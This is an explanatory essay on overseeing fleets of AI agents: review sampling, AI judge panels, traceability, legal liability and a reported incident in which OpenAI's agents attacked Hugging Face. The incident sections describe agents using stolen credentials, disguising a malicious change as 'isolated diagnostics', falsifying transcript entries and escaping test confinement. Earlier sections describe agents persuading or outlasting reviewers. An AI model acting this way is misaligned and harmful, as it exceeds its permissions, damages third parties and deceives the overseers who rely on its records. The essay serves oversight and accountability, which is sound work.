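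Larger panels add less than their size suggests. Using the formula for effective numbers, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones. The panel beat the best single judge by 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions and did worse than that judge on two others. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. It estimated that they were worth about 2.6 votes, though this panel beat each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. A panel can be worthwhile, but the operator should compare it with its best member on cases with known answers before paying to run the whole panel.

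A more expensive reviewer can't make up for missing information either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a judge costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not close the gap left by withholding the source material. Reviewers of the support agents' replies need the customer's message, the company's policy and the mandate.

Agents may also learn to persuade their reviewer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examined models trained to satisfy an AI judge, and a stronger judge from the same family still accepted 77% of the resulting errors. Repeated attempts can also get errors past a reviewer, without any training. If a reviewer accepts 3.5% of faulty changes and each attempt is independent, an agent that can resubmit freely has about a 51% chance of getting a faulty change accepted within 20 attempts. Operators should limit resubmissions and send repeated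 failures to a person.

### More code, and how much of it reaches users

Work can pass every review and still have little value. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Those who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

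Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do to review the code and prepare it for release. In their economic model, AI output is such a poor substitute for this work that even unlimited code would lead to a limited number of releases. They also found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of apps in their first three months had not.

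A release may contain more than it used to, so the gain could be larger than 30%. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, and they had little data on software that companies write for internal use. Still, an operator should not report the number of changes a fleet makes as a measure of its benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Developers active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper estimates that individual developers' use of AI multiplied pull requests by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone at once, which may or may not have been due to AI.

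A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, although the number per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues take the stable revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and as they acknowledge, the revert rate misses defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain.

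### How often research agents succeed

OpenAI reported in November 2026 how often its agents completed research tasks without help. EconoTimes gives these estimates:

| Tasks | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of a person's time | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August to mid-October) |
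| Writing code to run models for users | Not given | 25% (August to mid-October) |

The company cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

For OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures come from an updated method and count only success without intervention, so the two reports are not directly comparable.

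Leaving out uncertain cases can change a measured success rate a good deal. Suppose an operator delegates 1,000 tasks, can't judge 200 of them, and finds that 400 of the other 800 succeeded. Counting only those 800, the operator would report a 50% success rate, although the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks may well be the ones that most need a person's attention.

An operator that delegates 1,000 tasks at a 46% success rate still needs a check that can pick out the 460 or so good results. The success rates for each kind of task, which vary widely, are more useful than the overall rate because the operator can review the kinds that fail most often more closely or stop delegating them.

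### What a clean sample establishes

An operator who can't check every output can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen outputs are all sound, the defect rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no defects less than one time in twenty. For small rates, the upper limit on the defect rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 outputs with no defects, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

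These numbers suit a fleet that keeps producing the same kind of output. In a single batch of 10,000 outputs, where checking 30,000 is impossible, the operator has to examine 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding a lone defect.

The calculation also assumes that the check never misses a defect. An operator can estimate the share of defects that reviewers catch by planting known ones. If they catch only 70%, 300 apparently clean outputs rule out only defect rates above about 1.4%.

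How the operator draws the sample matters if faults are clustered. Suppose 500 agents each make 20 code changes, and one agent gets all 20 wrong. If reviewers read everything from 15 randomly chosen agents, they check 300 changes but have a 97% chance of missing the bad agent. If they instead read 300 changes drawn at random from the whole batch, the chance of missing all 20 bad ones falls to about 54%.

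A low overall rate can also hide a very high rate in one area. If 60 changes in a batch of 10,000 affect refunds and all 60 are wrong, the defect rate for the batch is only 0.6%. A random sample of 300 would contain about two on average, and reviewers might dismiss those as isolated slips. Reviewers should look for a common cause whenever they find a defect, and sample important areas separately.

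Even a large sample won't reveal a fault that reviewers can't see. For example, code may fail only on 29 February, or an agent may have created an administrator account that appears nowhere in its submitted work. Operators need targeted checks for such cases, including a comparison of accounts, permissions and files before and after the run. Targeted checks also make sense for anything irreversible or involving money or credentials, changes to the tests themselves, and work from agents that failed repeatedly. The results should be left out of the estimated defect rate, because the operator chose those outputs for being suspicious.

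### Accepting or rejecting 10,000 code changes

Suppose a fleet submits 10,000 changes to the support company's software. The numbers below are invented, apart from the probabilities. The company runs its own tests on each change, then on all of them together, because changes that work separately may conflict. The agents can't edit these tests or see all of them. All 10,000 changes pass.

A program outside the fleet then picks out the 200 changes whose effects the company could not fully undo, such as deleting customer records or sending emails. Two people separately review each change, and the company tries it on a copy of the system, with a backup that staff have already practised restoring.

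The other 9,800 changes are reversible, and the company decides it can tolerate a serious defect in fewer than 1% of them. It could check 300 and accept all 9,800 only if it finds no serious defects. But that rule would reject many good batches, so the company considers checking 800 and allowing up to three serious defects.

| Serious defects among the 9,800 | Chance of acceptance: 300 checked, none allowed | Chance of acceptance: 800 checked, up to three allowed |
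|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 73% | 99% |
| 49 (0.5%) | 22% | 42% |
| 98 (1%) | 5% | 4% |

Both rules usually reject a batch with 98 serious defects, but the one with the larger sample is much less likely to reject a good batch. The company chooses a sample of 800 and draws it at random after the agents have finished, so no agent can know which of its changes people will read. An AI reviewer also examines all 10,000 changes, and people read the 100 it rates most suspicious.

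Reviewing the random sample takes 200 hours at 15 minutes per change, and reviewing the suspicious changes takes 25. The irreversible changes take another 200 hours if each of the two reviewers needs half an hour per change. The total is 425 hours, compared with 2,500 for one person to read every change once at 15 minutes each.

The company writes down its decisions before anyone sees a result:

| What reviewers find | Decision |
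|---|---|
| Up to three serious defects in the random 800 | Fix them and accept the reversible changes, unless another row applies |
| Four or more | Reject all 9,800 |
| Two defects with the same cause or from the same agent | Check every change of that kind before accepting any of them |
| A serious defect in an irreversible change | Hold all 200 until the cause is known |
| A weakened test, a concealed action or a change outside the mandate | Reject the whole batch and investigate the run |

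After a rejection, the fleet or the staff must fix the cause before the company draws another sample. Otherwise someone could keep drawing samples until one passed by chance. If the batch still had 98 serious defects, it would have about a one in three chance of passing at least one of ten new samples.

Even after acceptance, the 9,800 changes could contain dozens of serious defects, so the company releases the changes to 1% of its customers first and compares their errors and complaints with everyone else's. It keeps the old version ready until the new one has run through at least one full billing cycle, because some faults in refunds will not appear before then.

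## Establishing what happened and who answers for it

A result can pass every check and still do harm later, and someone then has to find out how it happened. Suppose one of the 300 shops has a five-year electricity contract that nobody at the company remembers signing. An investigator has to trace the contract to the login used to accept it, and from there to the agent, its assignment and the person who launched the fleet.

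| Link | Record that establishes it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to login | The supplier's log of who accepted the contract and when | An agent used somebody else's password, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face |
| Login to agent | A separate login for every agent | All 300 agents share one login |
| Agent to assignment | The exact text the agent received, and which agent sent it | The orchestrator restated the job and kept no copy |
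| Assignment to action | Everything the agent read, wrote and did, with times | Another agent persuaded it through a channel that nobody recorded |
| Fleet to person | The launch instruction and the name of whoever approved it | A team account or a timer started the run |

If each of these five records survives for 95% of actions, and the losses are independent, all five survive for about 77% of actions (0.95^5). If the 300 shop agents took 12,000 actions, the company could not fully trace about 2,700 of them.

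Giving each agent its own login is an easy improvement, because with a shared login the supplier's log can only narrow the search to 300 agents. Subagents cause a different problem, because an orchestrator can drop a limit when it restates a job. An investigator will think the subagent disobeyed if they have only the employee's original request, or that the company set no limit if they have only the subagent's assignment. The company needs to keep both, along with every version in between.

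### Reconstructing one week at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to establish what happened, even with a lot of data. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts (records of one agent's reasoning and actions). They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 at list prices, or about $300 per transcript.

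OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On a second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could identify the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

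METR had asked for broader data after the first visit. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling the full set would have taken much longer, but later provided 1,196 transcripts that it had selected by a simple, transparent search. In a repeat of the test, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified some entries in the transcripts.

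The larger set still had gaps. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because an agent's container (the closed-off space it worked in) sometimes reset. A reset wiped the agent's recent memory and the record of it, but not its messages to other agents. One agent found messages it did not remember sending.

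Three people could not read all this, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took time to notice. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

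The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it "isolated diagnostics". The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no sign that its analysts were lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them.

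An operator can reduce this risk by having another developer's model do part of the analysis and by testing the analysts with planted incidents, as it would test human reviewers.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and agreed seven questions with them. The questions left out training, safeguards, and whether the agents had broken into other organisations for unrelated reasons. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred, and it commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR kept the right to say whether it thought a redaction was important. It stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions.

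The day before it agreed to these terms, METR published a list of what a full investigation needs. The table compares that list, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the access METR received.

| What METR said investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind 95% of the agents. |
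| Complete transcripts | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main message board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Wildeford compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the records. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In a letter to the company, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the investigators had received data about that site, and whether they had seen the prompts and orchestration records for the whole episode. Representative Greg Casar separately complained that OpenAI had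 not released the logs he had requested.

The investigators had already addressed part of this criticism in their report. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admitted that these concerns had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions. They also described OpenAI as very forthcoming and said it had supplied broader data when they asked.

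The criticism is more convincing about the questions the investigators could ask than about their answers. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's early explanation of why the agents attacked and disclosed the falsified records, neither of which helped the company. But OpenAI chose the questions, and it left out the ones about its own conduct.

A public body could fix that. Common Dreams reports a proposal by Arnold and Llerena for a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. It could compel documents and testimony, and companies would have to preserve evidence, as airlines must preserve wreckage. It could open an investigation only when clear triggers were met. It would still need a way to read a thousand enormous transcripts, and it would depend on logs that agents may have altered. METR argued in October 2026 that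 companies should therefore protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

Any operator may need to rerun an agent to find out why it did something, even though few will face a federal investigation. So a company that rents its model from a developer should ask before launch how long that exact version will remain available.

### An act that nobody foresaw

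Even when records can establish who did what, people can still disagree about who is to blame. Suppose a shop's AI agent finds a supplier's password exposed online, logs in, and copies other customers' contracts to see what discounts they received. The shop set a lawful goal, and nobody there foresaw this particular act.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they know enough about what it will do and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of machines that learn may have neither. If so, society has to either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

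This argument is strongest for a single agent and gets weaker as a fleet grows. A company that launches one agent can honestly say it did not expect trouble, while one that launches 10,000 has to allow for even very rare acts. The company can't predict which agent will misbehave or whose password that agent will find, but it can predict the general kind of event and decide whether to take the risk. Matthias's point still partly holds, because taking an unreasonable risk of theft is a different wrong from stealing.

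Even if someone must answer for the risk, it may be unclear who. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands: in governments, so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the result. At the company, one employee wrote the instruction, another gave the agents internet access, and a manager decided to save money on monitoring. The developer had trained a model that uses any password it finds. None of these actions was enough to cause the theft on its own.

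Thompson rejects automatically blaming whoever is at the top, and also rejects blaming everyone collectively, which in practice often means blaming nobody. A person is responsible if their act or omission contributed to the result and they had no good excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance that was not their own fault. The employee who wrote "find a cheaper supplier" may well be excused. Someone in the security team who had read about the attack on Hugging Face and still left the agents with open internet access would be harder to excuse.

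The person who gets the blame may be somebody else again. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human, who often had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the human in Elish's cases absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, much of the blame fell on control-room staff who had been working with confusing instruments. A fleet's equivalent is the night-shift worker who was responsible for 476 alerts and missed one. Elish's idea is a warning about unfair blame and doesn't identify who should answer instead.

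*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that an operator can apply in advance. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, as well as to the facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

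The shop agent fails the tracking condition because it responded to the company's reason for wanting a low price but ignored its reasons against theft. The fleet meets the tracing condition only if somebody at the company understood what 300 such agents could do together. If nobody did, the company lacked meaningful control from the start, and whoever approved the launch should answer for going ahead without it. Saying that they could not have known would be a poor defence, because finding out what the fleet could do was part of their job.

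OpenAI is in a worse position than the shop company. Both set a lawful goal, but OpenAI had trained the model, removed safeguards and received warnings for weeks. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, pointed out in a letter to Congress that OpenAI set the agents' objectives and controlled the safeguards meant to limit them.

### Legal routes to compensation

Courts ask similar questions, but they must also decide who pays. The rules vary by country and, in the United States, often by state. Five routes to liability matter most.

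| Route | What someone harmed by a fleet would have to show | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Whoever was careless, in shares if there were several |
| Employer's liability | An employee did wrong in the course of the job | The employer |
| Agency law | The operator authorised the deal, or led others to believe it had | The operator, which has to honour the deal |
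| Product liability | The model or software was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The developer, or a company that substantially changed the product |
| Strict liability | The activity is one for which the law requires no proof of fault | Whoever carries on the activity |

In negligence, the harm has to be foreseeable in kind, though usually not in detail. An American judge, Learned Hand, suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is careless if

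B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the shop agents could cause a loss of $2 million by misusing a password, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, and blocking them from outside accounts would cost $5,000. With 10 agents, P × L is about $2,000, so the company could reasonably do without the block. With 300 agents it is about $59,000, and leaving out the block is careless. Courts seldom have numbers this neat, but the example shows that an operator may owe more care simply because it launches more agents.

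Publicity also raises the standard for operators. Before July 2026, an operator could plausibly say that it had never heard of agents building a secret message board, but no one who runs a large fleet can plausibly say that now.

An employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful itself, and sometimes even if it had expressly forbidden the conduct. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus against written orders, and the company still had to pay because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. If the same rule applied to AI agents, OpenAI could not avoid liability by pointing out that its instructions ruled out other methods. But software is not an employee, so a court would have to extend the rule or find a human employee who did something wrong.

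Agency law has the same limit. An agent in this sense is a person who acts for someone else, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* explains that a computer program cannot be one. Operators can still be responsible for what their software does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it. The shop with the five-year contract may therefore have to honour it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

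Product liability shifts attention to the developer. A new EU directive that expressly treats software as a product will cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It may also be hard to show that a model is defective if it behaves well alone and badly only among 300 copies, and the developer will argue that the operator chose to run that many.

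Strict liability would avoid these arguments. American courts apply it to uncommon activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain very dangerous however careful people are. An ordinary customer-support fleet does not fit that description. A fleet that tests hacking skills with its safeguards removed comes closer, but the rule mainly covers physical harm. Strict liability could also discourage precautions, because an operator would get no credit for them, although an operator that has to pay for every accident has a good reason to prevent accidents.

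OpenAI was both developer and operator, which makes its case simpler than most. Suppose a bakery hires a marketing firm whose fleet runs on another company's model, and the agents post false reviews of rival bakeries. The developer should answer for dangerous tendencies it knew about and did not disclose. The marketing firm chose the permissions, the number of agents and the monitoring, so it should usually bear the largest share of responsibility. The bakery should also be responsible if it asked for the reviews, or saw them and said nothing. The three can shift the cost among themselves by contract, but those contracts do not bind the rival bakeries.

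Poor records hurt the operator more than its victims here. If all the agents belonged to the marketing firm, a rival doesn't have to prove which one wrote the review. But the firm must identify the agent if it wants to show that the model was at fault and recover its money from the developer.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

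California's lawsuit also alleges a wider pattern of attacks by OpenAI's agents on databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

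Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. He wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total, about the value of the credits METR used. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. The court orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

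In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri adds that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, has published detailed technical and independent reports, has strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with the attorney general.

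The point about other labs could help either side. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it could also have foreseen a problem that every lab had identified. The nuisance claim looks harder for the state, because Bonta has to show a danger to the public and the attack mainly harmed one company. The alleged attacks on other sites would help him show this if he can prove them.

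The suit does not ask the court to compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. Florida took a different approach in an earlier case about ChatGPT, pleading negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, and suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally (PPC Land, 2026). That case does not concern fleets of agents, but a ruling on whether strict liability applies to an AI model would affect their operators too.

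### What the new AI laws require

Laws written specifically for AI mostly regulate the companies that build the largest models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | Main duties | In force | Does it reach internal fleets? |
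|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Partly. It largely exempts research and testing before release. |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Assign competent human overseers, monitor, keep logs for at least six months | Legislators agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2027 | Yes, including a company's own use |
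| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Probably, for large developers, since it resembles California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 | Probably, for large developers |

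SB 53 is unusually clear about internal use. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will evade the developer's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of such risks. The duty to report incidents is narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that falsified records to fool an imaginary scorer meet that description.

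None of the three state laws covers the company with 300 shops, because it does not build large models. The EU's high-risk rules would not cover its search for cheaper electricity, but they would apply if it used a fleet to screen job applicants in Europe. The company must still obey ordinary laws on contracts, consumer protection, price-fixing and breaking into computers.

### Where an operator's power to act ends

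Someone who answers for a fleet needs the power to correct it, and that power depends on which of Reid and colleagues' three settings the fleet works in.

An organisation that governs every agent can read all the records, stop any agent and change any permission, so it alone is responsible for what they do. The support company is in this position as long as its 500 agents deal only with one another and the company's own systems.

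Where several organisations have agreed on rules, each has only part of that power. The shop company's agents might negotiate with suppliers' agents on a shared trading platform. If two of them get stuck in a loop and place 4,000 orders overnight, the company can stop its own agent but has to ask the supplier to stop the other. Each company also has a record of only its own side of the conversation. The platform's rules should therefore require every agent to identify its operator and both sides to keep matching records. They should also settle who can pause trading and who pays for orders placed before the pause.

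On an open network there is no such agreement. The company can block a stranger's agent or complain to whoever seems to run it, but its investigation may end at an anonymous login. In July, Hugging Face could shut its attackers out, but it could not stop the fleet or tell whose it was.

OpenAI meant to confine its tests to agents and systems it controlled, but its agents carried the tests onto the open internet. After that, OpenAI could stop the agents' runs but could not retrieve what they had copied or repair other companies' systems. An operator that loses control in this way should remain just as responsible, because it decided how hard it would be for the agents to get out, and outsiders had no say in that decision.

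### A record to complete before launch

All of this is easier to settle before anything goes wrong, so the support company could fill in a page like this before it starts its 500 agents. The details are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Maria Lopez, head of support. The exact wording is attached. |
| Who approved the limits and permissions? | Priya Shah, head of security, who has tested that the agents cannot exceed them |
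| Which model, and who made it? | Name, exact version and developer, and the date until which the developer will keep that version available |
| What is the worst we can reasonably foresee? | The agents expose all 12,000 customers' records |
| Who can stop the run? | The duty manager, alone and without asking. The last practice stop took four minutes. |
| Who can restart it? | Maria Lopez and Priya Shah together, once they have evidence that the cause is gone |
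| What do we record, and where? | Each agent's login, assignment, messages and actions, kept for two years where no agent can reach them |
| Who investigates? | Ana Costa, head of internal audit, with access to everything. She reports to the board, and nobody in support or security may edit her report. |
| Who tells the people we have harmed? | Tom Reed, within two working days |
| Who compensates them? | The company pays first and recovers what it can from insurers or the developer afterwards. Daniel Kim, finance director, can approve payments. |

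Naming a person is useful only if that person can keep the promises on the page. The duty manager needs the stop button and an assurance that a false alarm will not count against them. Daniel Kim needs money to pay for leaks. If an exposed record costs the company $50 to put right, a subagent that leaks its 24 records costs $1,200, which he could pay out of petty cash. But the subagents are copies of one another, so they could all make the same mistake, and the bill would then be $600,000. The company should have insurance or savings to cover that amount, or launch fewer agents.
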